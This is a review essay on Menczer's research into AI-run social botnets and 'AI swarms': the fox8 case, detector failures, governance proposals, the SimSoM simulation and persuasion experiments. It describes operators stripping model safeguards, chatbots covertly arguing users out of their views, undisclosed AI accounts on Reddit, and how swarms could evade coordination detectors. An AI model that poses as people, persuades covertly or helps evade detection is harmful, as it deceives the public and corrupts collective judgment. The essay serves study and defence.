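# Filippo Menczer on the harms and governance of AI-generated inauthentic content

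## What Menczer and his colleagues argue and propose

Filippo Menczer is a professor of informatics and computer science at Indiana University and a member of its Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe), which studies how information and manipulation spread online. OSoMe's *Annual Report* (2026) lists AI-driven manipulation, polarisation and online well-being among the year's subjects. Since 2023 Menczer has argued that generative AI lets a few operators pose as crowds, and that platforms and lawmakers should make this harder.

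Social bots are older than generative AI. A social bot is a social media account that software controls at least in part, and a botnet is a group of social bots under one operator. Yang and Menczer (2023) explain in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* that earlier bots mostly followed preset instructions. They could spam, follow other accounts and amplify a chosen message, but they could seldom hold a conversation or keep up a convincing personality. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, changed that. A language model learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, and it writes fluent prose on almost any subject by making that prediction repeatedly. Unlike a chatbot, which only exchanges text with its user, a social bot that runs on a language model has a name, a photograph, followers and a history of likes and replies.

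Menczer calls what such accounts produce "inauthentic", meaning that it misleads people about who or what produced it, or about how many people stand behind it. Inauthentic content can still be true. Suppose one operator runs a thousand accounts, and each complains, accurately, that a new bill would raise property taxes. Readers now believe that a thousand of their neighbours are angry. A man who shares a wrong figure under his own name, by contrast, has posted something false but authentic. A fact-checker would correct him but find nothing wrong with the thousand accounts, so researchers also look for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning accounts that act together while posing as independent people.

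### From cheap text to a false majority

Yang and Menczer first point out that OpenAI sells access to its models cheaply and that anyone can instruct them in ordinary language. Before such models existed, operators who wanted to post in volume had to reuse text, and reused text exposes a campaign. In an essay of 8 October 2024, *How foreign operations are manipulating social media to influence your views*, Menczer describes detection methods that rely on similar clues, searching for clusters of accounts that post in sync, amplify the same users or share identical sets of links and hashtags.

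Varied text also evades fact-checkers. Augenstein, Baldwin and 16 co-authors, including Menczer, note in *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) that fact-checkers give priority to claims that circulate widely. If a model rewrites one claim in a thousand ways and each version reaches fifty people, the claim reaches up to 50,000 people, but no single post spreads widely enough to attract a check. *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI*, a review of the field, cites a test of 13 language models in which most broadly complied with requests for disinformation and produced text that could pass as human.

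A model can then give each account a believable persona, with a biography, a way of talking and interests, and can answer strangers who reply. Augenstein and colleagues expect automation to make fake profiles both cheaper and better. The fox8 botnet, which Yang and Menczer found on Twitter in 2023, was an early case.

Personas matter because platforms show people posts from the accounts they follow, so an operator who persuades real users to follow inauthentic accounts gets his posts into their feeds. Menczer calls this infiltration, and in his group's simulations it did more damage than any other single tactic. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* raises an old objection to this kind of argument, which is that the hard part for bad actors is distributing content, since generating it was never the bottleneck. Easily generated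 personas would make distribution easier too if infiltration works, but if real users ignore them, easily generated text achieves very little. Menczer's argument therefore depends more on whether the personas gain real followers than on how well their posts are written.

Once the accounts have an audience, they can endorse one another's posts with likes, reposts and replies until a view looks popular. This creates synthetic consensus, a false impression of broad agreement. Augenstein and colleagues cite evidence that people check a claim less, and share it more, when many others seem to have liked or shared it.

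The last step concerns public judgment. Crowds often estimate better than individuals because independent errors tend to cancel. Averaging a hundred independent guesses cuts the typical random error to about a tenth of a single guess's error, but averaging a hundred copies of one guess doesn't reduce it. A reader who mistakes a thousand coordinated posts for a thousand separate opinions is unknowingly averaging copies.

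This last step has the least support. Menczer wrote in 2024 that it remained unclear whether online campaigns can sway elections, partly because researchers cannot ethically run the experiments that would settle it. DiResta (2026) wrote in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still uncertain whether they change public opinion.

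### The AI swarm

The fullest version of the argument appeared in the journal *Science* on 22 January 2026. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a group of 22 that includes Menczer and the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

1. The agents keep lasting identities and a memory of what they have done.
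2. They work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content.
3. They adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to people's responses.
4. They need very little human oversight.
5. They can operate across several platforms.

The second and third properties are the main differences between a swarm and a conventional botnet. A botnet repeats a script on a schedule, while a swarm could try thousands of messages, see which ones people respond to and spread the successful versions through its accounts, without any two accounts having to post the same sentence. By this standard, fox8 was a botnet rather than a swarm, since its accounts appeared to follow preset rules and used ChatGPT only to write the text. Real campaigns will probably have only some of the properties. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), an October paper that uses Mali and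 Ethiopia as its cases, therefore treats swarms as a matter of degree, along dimensions that researchers can study separately.

In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a campaign on Twitter in which 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute these limited results partly to the cost and slowness of human labour, which they think AI would remove. That inference is reasonable for reach but weaker for persuasion, because a campaign can reach many more people without influencing them.

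The first possible harms that Menczer and his colleagues list are synthetic consensus and the loss of independent judgment. Swarms might also feed different communities separate versions of reality, harass journalists and politicians until they leave public life, and push people to vote or to stay at home. They might raise doubts about courts and electoral commissions. If users stop trusting what they read, some may withdraw into private groups, while ranking algorithms may rely more on fame and verification badges, so that ordinary people lose their audience. Large amounts of fabricated text could also contaminate the data that companies use to train later models.

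Schroeder and colleagues call all of these pathways "conditional claims". They write that the harms may arise especially where recommendation systems, advertising markets and moderation reward coordinated messages of uncertain origin, and where platforms earn more from engagement than from authenticity. A move to smaller communities or a return to verified news outlets could reduce some of the harms. They make a stronger claim about the contamination of training data, calling the threat "not theoretical". They point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few humans visit, apparently so that web crawlers will collect them. The network is good evidence of an attempt to contaminate training data, but not of how much the attempt has changed what models write.

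Schroeder, Cha and colleagues added this caution later. In their 2025 preprint, *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, they wrote without any such condition that swarm capabilities "convert into at least five cascading harms".

### The proposals, 2023 to 2026

The earliest proposal would require proof about content before it reaches a large audience. It goes back to *Addressing the harms of AI-generated inauthentic content* (2023), a two-page commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by Menczer, David Crandall, Yong-Yeol Ahn and Apu Kapadia. Yang and Menczer cite it for a rule under which a platform might have to challenge an account to prove that content is organic before many people can see it. Augenstein and colleagues cite it for a similar rule, which would require proof of provenance before content can spread widely. Provenance means evidence of where content came from and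 how someone made or altered it. Standards for images and video already supply this through cryptographic signatures, which reveal any later tampering with the record of a file's creation, and Augenstein and colleagues suggest doing something similar for text. Text is harder because anyone can retype what a chatbot wrote.

Requiring proof only from people who seek a mass audience is attractive because most people would be unaffected. Someone who posts to two hundred friends, for example, would not have to prove anything. But somebody has to decide how large an audience should trigger the requirement and what counts as proof, and Yang and Menczer expressly leave the precise regulations to others.

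In the October 2024 essay, Menczer argued that regulation should target the dissemination of AI content rather than its generation. A law can oblige an AI company to refuse certain requests or to put a watermark, a hidden signal that software can later detect, into everything its model writes. Such a law is much harder to enforce against an operator who runs a downloaded open model on his own computers, but he still needs a social media platform to reach the public. Menczer also asked platforms to make fake accounts and automated posting harder, and to require accounts that post at very high rates to prove they are human. His proposed check on content had changed a little by then. Platforms could require a creator to prove the content's "accuracy or provenance" before it reached a large number of people, and checking accuracy would require them to decide what is true.

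In the 2025 preprint, Menczer and his colleagues divided the work among more parties. They proposed that platforms monitor constantly for coordinated accounts and rehearse against simulated swarms before each election. AI companies should test how persuasive their models are and publish the scores before release. Companies should also disclose within 24 hours whether the entities that interact with users are human or automated. To oversee these efforts, they proposed an "AI Influence Observatory" backed by the United Nations. Its board would include delegates of member states, independent technologists and civil society watchdogs. The observatory would collect signals from platforms, issue rapid warnings and publicly certify incidents.

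By January 2026 the proposed observatory had become a network of academic groups, non-governmental organisations and multilateral institutions. In the *Science* article, it would standardise evidence and speed up a collective response, while national regulators would impose any penalties. The change makes it harder for one government to capture or block the body, but it also leaves nobody clearly in charge. The article also replaces the 24-hour deadline with a call for companies to disclose "promptly" when they flag an account for coordinated inauthentic activity, and to have a process for false positives, the real people whom a detector wrongly marks as bots.

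The published article discusses financial incentives in more depth than the preprint, which called the trade in fake engagement a key priority but gave it only one sentence. Schroeder and colleagues argue that platforms have little incentive to act, because inauthentic accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue and users cannot tell which platforms are full of bots. They therefore suggest that advertising markets and app stores could drop platforms that do not comply. They want platforms to pay nothing for content that swarms spread, to discount synthetic engagement when they rank posts and share revenue, and to publish audited figures on bot traffic. They do not expect to stop every attack, and these measures fit the stated aim of their technical defences, which is to raise attackers' costs. The measures also need political backing, and Schroeder and colleagues admit that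 domestic politicians are often among the most prolific sources of manipulation and may not want to restrain it.

Menczer's own list the following month was shorter. In an essay that the South African site Stuff republished as *Swarms of AI bots can sway people* (2026), he called for giving researchers access to platform data, watermarking and labeling AI content, and making fake engagement less profitable. Data access would help his own laboratory, but there is also a public case for it. Yang and Menczer warned in 2023 that, after Twitter ended free access for researchers, nobody might be able to repeat their study or find new botnets of the same kind. The call for watermarks fits less well with his earlier writing. Augenstein and colleagues had said that malicious actors would easily bypass them, and the 2024 essay had abandoned the idea of controlling generation for much the same reason.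 Watermarks can still identify AI content from people who are careless or have no reason to hide its origin.

### A right to speak and a right to be seen

Any rule that makes a post's reach depend on a check is open to the charge of censorship. Menczer answered this in the 2024 essay by arguing that "the right of free speech is not a right of exposure". He added that attention is limited, so an operation that fills people's feeds hides the posts of real users and can itself be a form of censorship.

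This argument works well as a defence of what platforms already do. A feed has to rank posts somehow, and a user whose post lands near the bottom has lost no right. It works less well as a defence of a legal duty, and in the 2023 version platforms "might be required" to operate the gate. If a law let anyone print a pamphlet but demanded identity papers from anyone who printed more than a thousand, few people would say it left the press free, because people print pamphlets for others to read. The point about attention also applies to advertisers and influencers, who push ordinary posts out of sight too, and few people call that censorship. A botnet differs from them because it deceives people, so the case for a check has to rest on the deception.

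The burden would also fall unevenly. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, warn that a duty to prove human authorship would penalise people who rely on AI to write, such as non-native speakers, and could create a "two-tier public sphere" in which only text written without AI gains visibility. Six of them also signed the *Science* article, which raises other concerns about identity checks. Millions of people online have no identity documents, and dissidents and whistleblowers need anonymity to speak safely. The article suggests that platforms could verify a person once and then let that person post without a name, though this would help only whistleblowers who trust the verifier.

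*Moderating Synthetic Content* raises a different objection, that moderation rules should depend on whether a post is harmful and not on the technology behind it, because there is no reason to moderate benign content. A clearly labeled deepfake of a politician, for example, may be harmless satire. This is an argument against the 2023 gate, at least if "organic" means that no machine wrote the words. It is a weaker argument against searching for coordination, because the thousand accurate complaints about property taxes are all benign when a moderator reads them one at a time, and the deception appears only when someone looks at the accounts together.

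In their *Science* article, Schroeder and colleagues take that second position. They want detectors to use behaviour and origin to judge whether accounts are authentic and independent, and to ignore what posts mean, so that no central authority has to rule on truth. This is a good reply to the fear of an official truth and a clear improvement on the "accuracy" test of 2024, but it does not remove the burden on lawful speakers. Trade unions, fan clubs and protest movements also post similar messages in bursts, and Schroeder and colleagues concede that telling these groups apart from a swarm is a challenge.

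Some deception would also pass the test. Kunst and colleagues describe "cyborg propaganda", in which a campaign's app sends real, verified supporters AI-written posts in each supporter's own style, and the supporters publish them with a couple of taps. Every account belongs to a genuine person who agreed to post, so the accounts would pass an identity check, but the audience does not know that one organiser is directing them. Defenders could reply that this helps people without money or fluent prose get heard. Kunst and colleagues take that argument seriously but think it fails for current commercial tools, which hide who gives the directions and encourage quick approval over real editing. They would require the companies that run such apps to register as political action committees, the bodies that raise and spend campaign money in the United States, and would not require the supporters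 to prove anything.

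## What has been observed on real platforms

Operators of inauthentic accounts try to stay hidden, and researchers often find the accounts only because an operator was careless. ChatGPT refuses certain requests, and in early 2023 its refusals often included the words "as an AI language model". An operator who posted its output to Twitter without filtering it would post the refusals too.

Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for that phrase and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts from October 2022 to April 2023. In a sample of 100 accounts they checked by hand, 76% probably belonged to people who were quoting ChatGPT or reposting someone who had. But some of the bot-like accounts kept linking to the same three websites: fox8.news, cryptnomics.org and globaleconomics.news. Yang and Menczer identified 1,140 bots by collecting every account in their results that linked to any of the three. These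 bots made up the fox8 botnet, the first well-documented case of a malicious botnet that used ChatGPT.

### The fox8 botnet

Individually, the accounts looked ordinary. Most were more than seven years old. On average, 26% of a bot's posts were original tweets, 36% were replies, and 38% were retweets or quotes. Many bots posted selfies stolen from Instagram and other sites.

Yang and Menczer saw the pattern only when they looked at the accounts together. Each bot had about 14 other fox8 bots among its followers, with little variation between bots, whereas follower counts among real users vary enormously. Two fox8 accounts were also about 12 times as likely to be linked by a reply as two accounts from a comparison group of users who had posted the same phrase but did not belong to the botnet.

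The bots were apparently run for money, and they mostly promoted cryptocurrency hashtags and accounts. Only about 3% of their tweets linked to the three websites. These sites, registered within two days of each other in February 2023, carried articles from outlets such as Vox and Forbes and prompted visitors to install suspicious software.

Of the 1,205 recent tweets in which the bots revealed themselves, 81% were refusals to write something harmful. Harmless requests seldom produce refusals, so this doesn't mean that most of the botnet's output was abusive.

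The Fox8 bots averaged 74 followers, about 60 of them from outside the botnet. The botnet shows that one operator can run a thousand personas. But the outside followers may have included other bots as well as real people, so Fox8 is weak evidence of infiltration, which Menczer's wider argument depends on.

### Why the detectors failed

Yang and Menczer first tried Botometer, their own observatory's tool for finding bots on Twitter. It combines more than 1,000 features of an account's profile, posts and network into a score from 0 to 5. With the cut-off at 2.5, it caught almost none of the bots. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT existed, on bots that behaved less like people.

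Tools that look for machine-written text did little better at first. GPTZero, a commercial detector, gave scores near zero even to tweets containing ChatGPT's refusals. OpenAI's own detector showed more promise on single tweets, so Yang and Menczer averaged its scores over each account's posts. They tested this method on the 1,140 fox8 bots and 1,140 human accounts whose tweets dated from years before ChatGPT. It reached an F1 of 0.84 at the best cut-off.

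F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of flagged accounts that are bots. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so the result runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either part is low. The score of 0.84 would probably be lower on Twitter itself, because half the accounts in this test were bots, an implausibly high share for ChatGPT-run accounts on the platform in 2023.

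Yang and Menczer then tried the method on a random sample of Twitter accounts from May 2023. It flagged 815 of the 1,986 accounts, or 41%. They manually checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few that looked suspicious, none of which they could definitely tie to a language model. Many of the false positives had posted just one or two very short tweets. The cut-off was 52.7, and the phrases "thank you" and "amen" each scored above 60.

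An invented example shows how much a detector's F1 score depends on the share of accounts that are bots. Suppose that 1% of 1,000 accounts are bots, and that a detector catches all of them but also flags 41% of humans. It flags the 10 bots and about 406 of the 990 people, so only 2.4% of its flags are correct and its F1 score is 0.05. If half of the accounts were bots, the same error rates would give an F1 score of 0.83.

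Detectors have improved since then. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that detectors now rarely flag human writing but sometimes miss AI text that imitates real authors. If the false positive rate in the example fell from 41% to 1%, about half of the flags would be correct. That would be a large improvement, but not enough to justify suspending people automatically. Missing such imitations also helps botnet operators, who want each persona to sound like a particular person.

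### Looking for accounts that act together

Another approach is to ignore who wrote a post and look for the signs of coordination that Menczer described in 2024, such as shared links and synchronised posting. A text detector might flag a pensioner who asks a chatbot to tidy his grammar, but a coordination detector would not. The coordination detector might also catch a hundred people paid to push the same link, whom the text detector would miss.

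Fox8 was easy to detect with this approach. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026), which Menczer co-wrote, tested three existing methods on it. Comparing the posts that accounts retweet and comparing when they are active each reached an F1 of 0.99. Comparing hashtags produced no false positives but found only 21% of the bots.

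The same methods did far worse on 32 other influence campaigns on Twitter. Average F1 fell to 0.53 for retweets, 0.56 for hashtags and 0.76 for timing. Half the accounts in each test belonged to the campaign, so a program that flagged every account would have scored 0.67. Scores also varied widely by campaign. The retweet method scored 0.99 on one Chinese and one Ugandan campaign and zero on nine others.

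One reason is that the innocent accounts in the fox8 test belonged to unrelated people, while those in the other tests had discussed the same topics as the campaign at the same time. People who care about an event share the same articles, use the same hashtags and post in the same hours. Even with the timing method, the best of the three, only 64% of flagged accounts on average belonged to a campaign. On a real platform, where campaign accounts make up far less than half of the total, the method would flag many more genuine activists for each operator it caught.

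Ariyarathne and colleagues proposed a fourth method, which tracks how an account's behaviour changes. It turns the account's history into a string of letters, such as T for a post, r for a repost and p for a reply. The software cuts the string wherever the user paused for more than an hour and measures how much each session differs from the one before. The method scored 0.94 on fox8 and averaged 0.88 on the 32 campaigns. However, the classifier judged each account using the correct labels for the other accounts in the test. The result shows that members of one campaign resemble each other, which is useful if a platform has already caught some of them. It is less clear that the method would find a new campaign, since the researchers also found that these patterns differ between campaigns.

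Varying posts with AI removes the repeated sentences that used to expose botnets, but it doesn't hide shared links or retweets, which is why fox8 was still detectable. A more careful operator could vary these too, but the accounts would then be less useful for making any one post look popular. A swarm is harder to detect when its accounts all argue for the same opinion in different words and without a common link. The similarity is then in the posts' meaning, which Schroeder and colleagues want detectors to ignore.

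### Campaigns from 2024 to 2026

Later reports about "AI bots" support different claims about a campaign, which may use AI to write its posts, coordinate its accounts, or run with almost no human help. Each claim needs its own evidence, and few observers can see all three kinds. An AI company knows what its customers ask for but seldom sees everything they do with the answers, while a social media platform sees how accounts behave but usually can't tell which software wrote their posts.

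*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) examines the 2024 US presidential election. Grimme, a researcher at the University of Münster, planted GPT-written messages in real streams of posts and used them to compare several detectors. He then grouped the detection results by user, time and topic, so that the evidence came from clusters rather than single posts. The method recovered the artificial campaigns, and on real election data it found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity.

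Grouping is a sensible way to handle short posts, but it reduces only random errors. If supporters of one candidate polished their posts with a chatbot, they could produce a cluster even if no single operator ran their accounts. Grimme knew which messages in the planted streams were artificial, but real election posts have no such labels. His study is therefore better evidence for the spread of AI text than for organised deception.

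In 2026 two companies, including OpenAI, reported campaigns about American data centres. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June, describes ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that generated comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI banned the accounts. It also said the campaigns in its report had little real-world reach, according to HNGN's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to inflame U.S. tech debates, OpenAI says* (2026).

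X (formerly Twitter) announced a larger discovery in August. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* (2026) reports that the farm had about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had posted about data centres. X called these accounts "suspected Chinese" but did not disclose who ran them, how many people they reached or what the rest of the farm was doing. If X is right, this was large-scale coordinated inauthentic behaviour, but the announcement is not evidence that a language model wrote the posts.

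TechRadar points out that real data supported many of the complaints about electricity bills. It also reported that Republicans had called on the FBI to investigate hostility to data centres as a Chinese operation. Two hundred fake accounts would be a poor reason to doubt that real people object to higher bills.

In August, Meta found dozens of Iranian accounts on Facebook and Instagram that posed as Americans and used AI to make political posts and memes, according to Skai.gr's *Meta* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (2026) described an Iranian network that invented journalists to plant articles and a Russian network that ran a fake research centre aimed at Latin America.

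In the Russian case, people still did much of the work. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre recruited local staff who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. These staff wrote much of the centre's published research themselves, while the operators used ChatGPT for other jobs, such as forging leaked documents. A text detector would have correctly classified most of the centre's output as human-written.

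The claim of near-complete autonomy comes from a New York Times investigation of September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), campaigns linked to Iran and China used freely available Chinese models to build AI agents, programs that can carry out online tasks by themselves. Adelson (2026), in ynet's *Disturbing and Especially Dangerous*, reports that the operators removed the models' safeguards and connected the models to agents, which opened thousands of fake profiles, wrote posts and replied to users on X, Instagram, Facebook and TikTok. A company in Tel Aviv also used agents to control a thousand accounts that joined a debate about elections.

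If this is accurate, it supports Menczer's view that controls on generation do little against operators who run downloaded models. But the evidence is hard to assess from outside. The newspaper relied on security researchers and unnamed US officials, as the Turkish news agency Anadolu notes in *China, Iran and Israel's AI Influence Campaigns on Social Media* (2026). Autonomy is also only part of the definition of an AI swarm. Software that opens accounts and posts by itself may still follow a fixed plan, without learning which messages work.

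| Case | AI-made content | Coordination | Almost no human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| fox8, 2023 | Yes, in the tweets that gave the bots away | Yes | No, the bots seemed to follow preset rules |
| US election, 2024 | Likely, according to a detector | Clusters, with no known operator | Not shown |
| ChatGPT accounts on data centres, June 2026 | Yes, according to OpenAI | Likely | Not shown |
| X's bot farm, August 2026 | Not shown | Yes, according to X | Not shown |
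| Iranian accounts on Meta's platforms, August 2026 | Yes, according to Meta | Yes, according to Meta | Not shown |
| Russian research centre, October 2026 | Partly | Yes, according to OpenAI | No, people did much of the work |
| New York Times investigation, September 2026 | Reported | Reported | Reported, partly by unnamed officials |

### What outsiders cannot see

A simple keyword filter would have kept fox8's refusals off Twitter, and Yang and Menczer might never have found the botnet. They call it "likely the tip of the iceberg". They may be right, but cases exposed by carelessness don't show how many careful operators there are. Checking accounts by hand doesn't settle the question either, because the few suspicious accounts the two researchers found among their top 250 could mean that AI bots were rare or that the good ones looked human even to experts.

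Even a complete list of bots would not show whether anyone believed them. Follower counts and replies measure only contact, and none of these cases tracked what readers thought before and after they saw the posts, so experiments are needed to measure belief.

Researchers have lost much of their access to platform data. Yang and Menczer used Twitter's API, an interface that lets software request posts and account details in bulk, to search months of old tweets, download the bots' follower lists and draw a random sample of other users. Twitter suspended free access for researchers in 2023. The ability to draw a random sample is perhaps the greatest loss, because only the sample showed that the detector, despite its F1 of 0.84, flagged two in five ordinary accounts.

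Platforms can still run such checks on themselves, but outsiders have to trust the results, as they do with X's 200,000 accounts. Ariyarathne and colleagues published their new method in 2026 and tested it only on data from before Twitter became X.

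## What simulations and experiments show about influence

Releasing a botnet on real users to see whether it changes their minds would be unethical, so Menczer's group studies bots on a simulated platform. *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) describes an early version. *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes a more realistic one, called SimSoM.

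### Inside the model

SimSoM starts from a real network of 10,006 Twitter accounts from June 2017, each following about 180 others. Truong and colleagues chose active users who had shared at least one link to a low-quality news source, to get a community vulnerable to misinformation. They removed likely bots, then added about 500 simulated bots, one for every twenty real accounts.

Each simulated user has a feed that holds the 15 most recent posts from the accounts the user follows. When a user's turn comes, the user either writes a new post or reposts something from the feed, with equal probability, and the result enters the feeds of all the user's followers. The probability of choosing a particular post to repost is:

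appeal × engagement × recency ÷ the sum of that product over every post in the feed

Appeal is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how tempting a post is. Engagement is how many times the accounts a user follows have shared the post, and recency decreases as the post ages.

Suppose a feed holds three posts, equally recent and shared once each, with appeals of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and a bot wrote the last one. A user who reposts something will pick the bot's post 60% of the time (0.9 ÷ 1.5, the sum of the appeals). If a second bot in the user's network had also shared it, its engagement would double and the figure would rise to 75%, so bots gain by sharing one another's posts. But under the paper's formula, the average human post has an appeal of about 0.17, and only one in 100,000 exceeds 0.9.

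In Truong and colleagues' simulation, every post has a quality from 0 to 1, which represents traits such as accuracy and originality. Human posts average about 0.9, and bot posts always score zero. The researchers compare the average quality of all posts in human users' feeds with the average in a run without bots.

In the model, quality has no effect on what users repost, and among human posts it is unrelated to appeal. Average quality therefore falls only because bot posts push human posts out of feeds. If average quality drops to 60% of its normal value, posts that began with bots fill about 40% of the feeds. The model is therefore about whose posts fill people's feeds, and it would run the same way if the bots' posts were accurate.

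### What the simulated bots achieve

In SimSoM, infiltration is the probability that a user follows any given bot. The average user follows five of the 500 bots at 1% infiltration and 50 at 10%, when bots make up more than a fifth of the accounts that user follows. Truong and colleagues also varied flooding, in which bots share each post up to 64 times, and deception, the probability that a bot's post has the maximum appeal of 1.

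| Infiltration | Flooding | Deception | Average quality, compared with no bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | None | Less than 50% |
| 1% | 64 times | None | Less than 70% |
| 1% | None | Every bot post | About 70% |
| 10% | 64 times | None | 40% |
| 10% | None | Every bot post | 40% |
| 10% | 64 times | Every bot post | 30% |

Truong and colleagues conclude that infiltration is the most harmful tactic. That ranking depends partly on the ranges they chose. They tested flooding and deception alone at only 1% infiltration, and gaining ten times as many followers may be much harder than posting 64 times as often. But the other tactics do depend on infiltration, because a bot without followers reaches nobody in this model, however often it posts.

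In the simulations, a doubling of reposts was also associated with a larger increase in views for bot posts (about 74%) than for human posts (47%).

In the 2019 preprint, quality instead dropped abruptly once users followed about 1% of the bots, and beyond that point the appeal of the bots' posts made little difference. The 2024 figures are a better guide, because the earlier model assumed that a human post's appeal equaled its quality and did not let engagement or recency affect what users reposted.

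In the 2024 simulations, at 10% infiltration, average quality was higher when bots targeted influential users than when they picked followers at random. This is surprising, because influential users can spread bot content to large audiences. But a feed holds only 15 posts, so once bot content fills an influential user's feed, more of it has no effect, and meanwhile fewer ordinary users follow bots. Lou and colleagues had found the same above 1% infiltration, but below that level targeting influential users was slightly more harmful, at least when users mostly reposted and wrote little of their own. The best strategy for a bot operator would therefore depend on how many followers the bots could get and on the operator's aims, since an operator who wants to reach one party's supporters doesn't care about the average feed.

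All of these results assume that bots infiltrate the community, and SimSoM can't estimate how likely that is. To reach 10% infiltration, each bot must gain about 1,000 followers in a community of 10,000 people. The fox8 bots averaged only about 60 followers from outside the botnet across all of Twitter.

### From feeds to beliefs

The simulated users in SimSoM have no beliefs. They see posts and pass them on, and the bots neither reply to them nor read what they write. Truong and colleagues say that they examined only whether bots can suppress quality, not whether they can bring people round to a particular opinion. They point to other mathematical models in which a small, stubborn minority pulls everyone to its view, but in those models people adopt opinions from their neighbours by simple rules, and whether real people do so is what needs testing.

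The summary line of Menczer's early 2026 essay in The Conversation, *Swarms of AI bots can sway people's beliefs*, is less cautious. It describes a simulation in which bots "powered by today's AI" infiltrate networks and "influence what people believe". The simulation is most likely SimSoM, which the *Science* article also cites on infiltration. If so, the summary is wrong on two points, because SimSoM's bots don't run on AI and the model doesn't represent beliefs.

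The comparison with real data also gives the model little support, because the model can match different findings with different settings. Lou and colleagues could reproduce a finding that low-quality and high-quality articles were about equally popular, and by increasing infiltration or deception they could also reproduce a finding that false news spreads further. Platforms have also changed, and feeds now show many posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow. A bot might therefore reach people without gaining any followers, or a ranking algorithm might show its posts to few people despite its followers. Truong and colleagues list this among the model's limitations.

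### Experiments on persuasion

Experiments on people can measure belief directly, and they leave little doubt that AI can persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

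Compared with that control group, AI moved opinions by about 13 points, ordinary people recruited online by 4.7, and elite debaters by 8.3, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. When participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7.

The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to about 50 words and a minute and a half per reply, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

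This matters for swarms because a bot that poses as a person has to write like one, and producing three hundred words in under a second would give it away. A disguised bot would lose its advantage over champion debaters, but it would still argue about as well as they do, and an operator can run thousands of such bots. The operator can't easily reproduce the study's setting, though, in which people were paid to take part in conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes.

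Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the open conversation.

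Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force people into a debate. That seems right for chatbots, which mostly discuss a subject only once it comes up. It applies less well to swarms, which can put their subject in people's feeds every day, although people can scroll past.

The closest thing to a field test of AI personas took place on Reddit's r/changemyview, a forum where users invite others to argue them out of an opinion. A University of Zurich team ran AI accounts there without telling users that they were talking to machines. The team reported in a draft that the accounts changed minds at three to six times the human rate. That rate would surely be lower elsewhere, because people who post on this forum have asked to be persuaded. The team dropped its plans to publish after the forum's moderators objected. *How Far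 Did They Go?* (2026) examines the tactics that the accounts used.

An AI can persuade people without getting them to spread its message. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could raise or lower belief, though later corrections reversed the increase. The participants then wrote mock social media posts. Debunking had a large effect on what they wrote, while promoting the conspiracy had little. If that holds on real platforms, the people a swarm convinces would do less to spread its message than a simple picture of contagion suggests.

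### Crowds of fake peers

In all of these experiments, a person faces one persuader at a time. The warning about swarms is mainly about synthetic consensus, the false appearance that many people agree. Andrea Baronchelli, a co-author of the *Science* article, told City St George's, his university in London, that the risk is shifting from persuasion to "the manipulation of perceived social norms". A swarm can influence people without winning any arguments if they go along with what they think the majority believes. On this view, the weak result for covert chatbots is reassuring about chatbots but provides little evidence about synthetic consensus.

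The older evidence on crowds is suggestive. Lou and colleagues cite research in which people who saw one another's judgments became more alike and more confident, but less accurate. A 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, which Schroeder and colleagues cite, more closely resembles a swarm. Small online groups settled on a name for a face in a photograph, and then the researchers' accomplices, posing as ordinary members, began to push a different name. Once the accomplices made up about a quarter of a group, the others usually switched.

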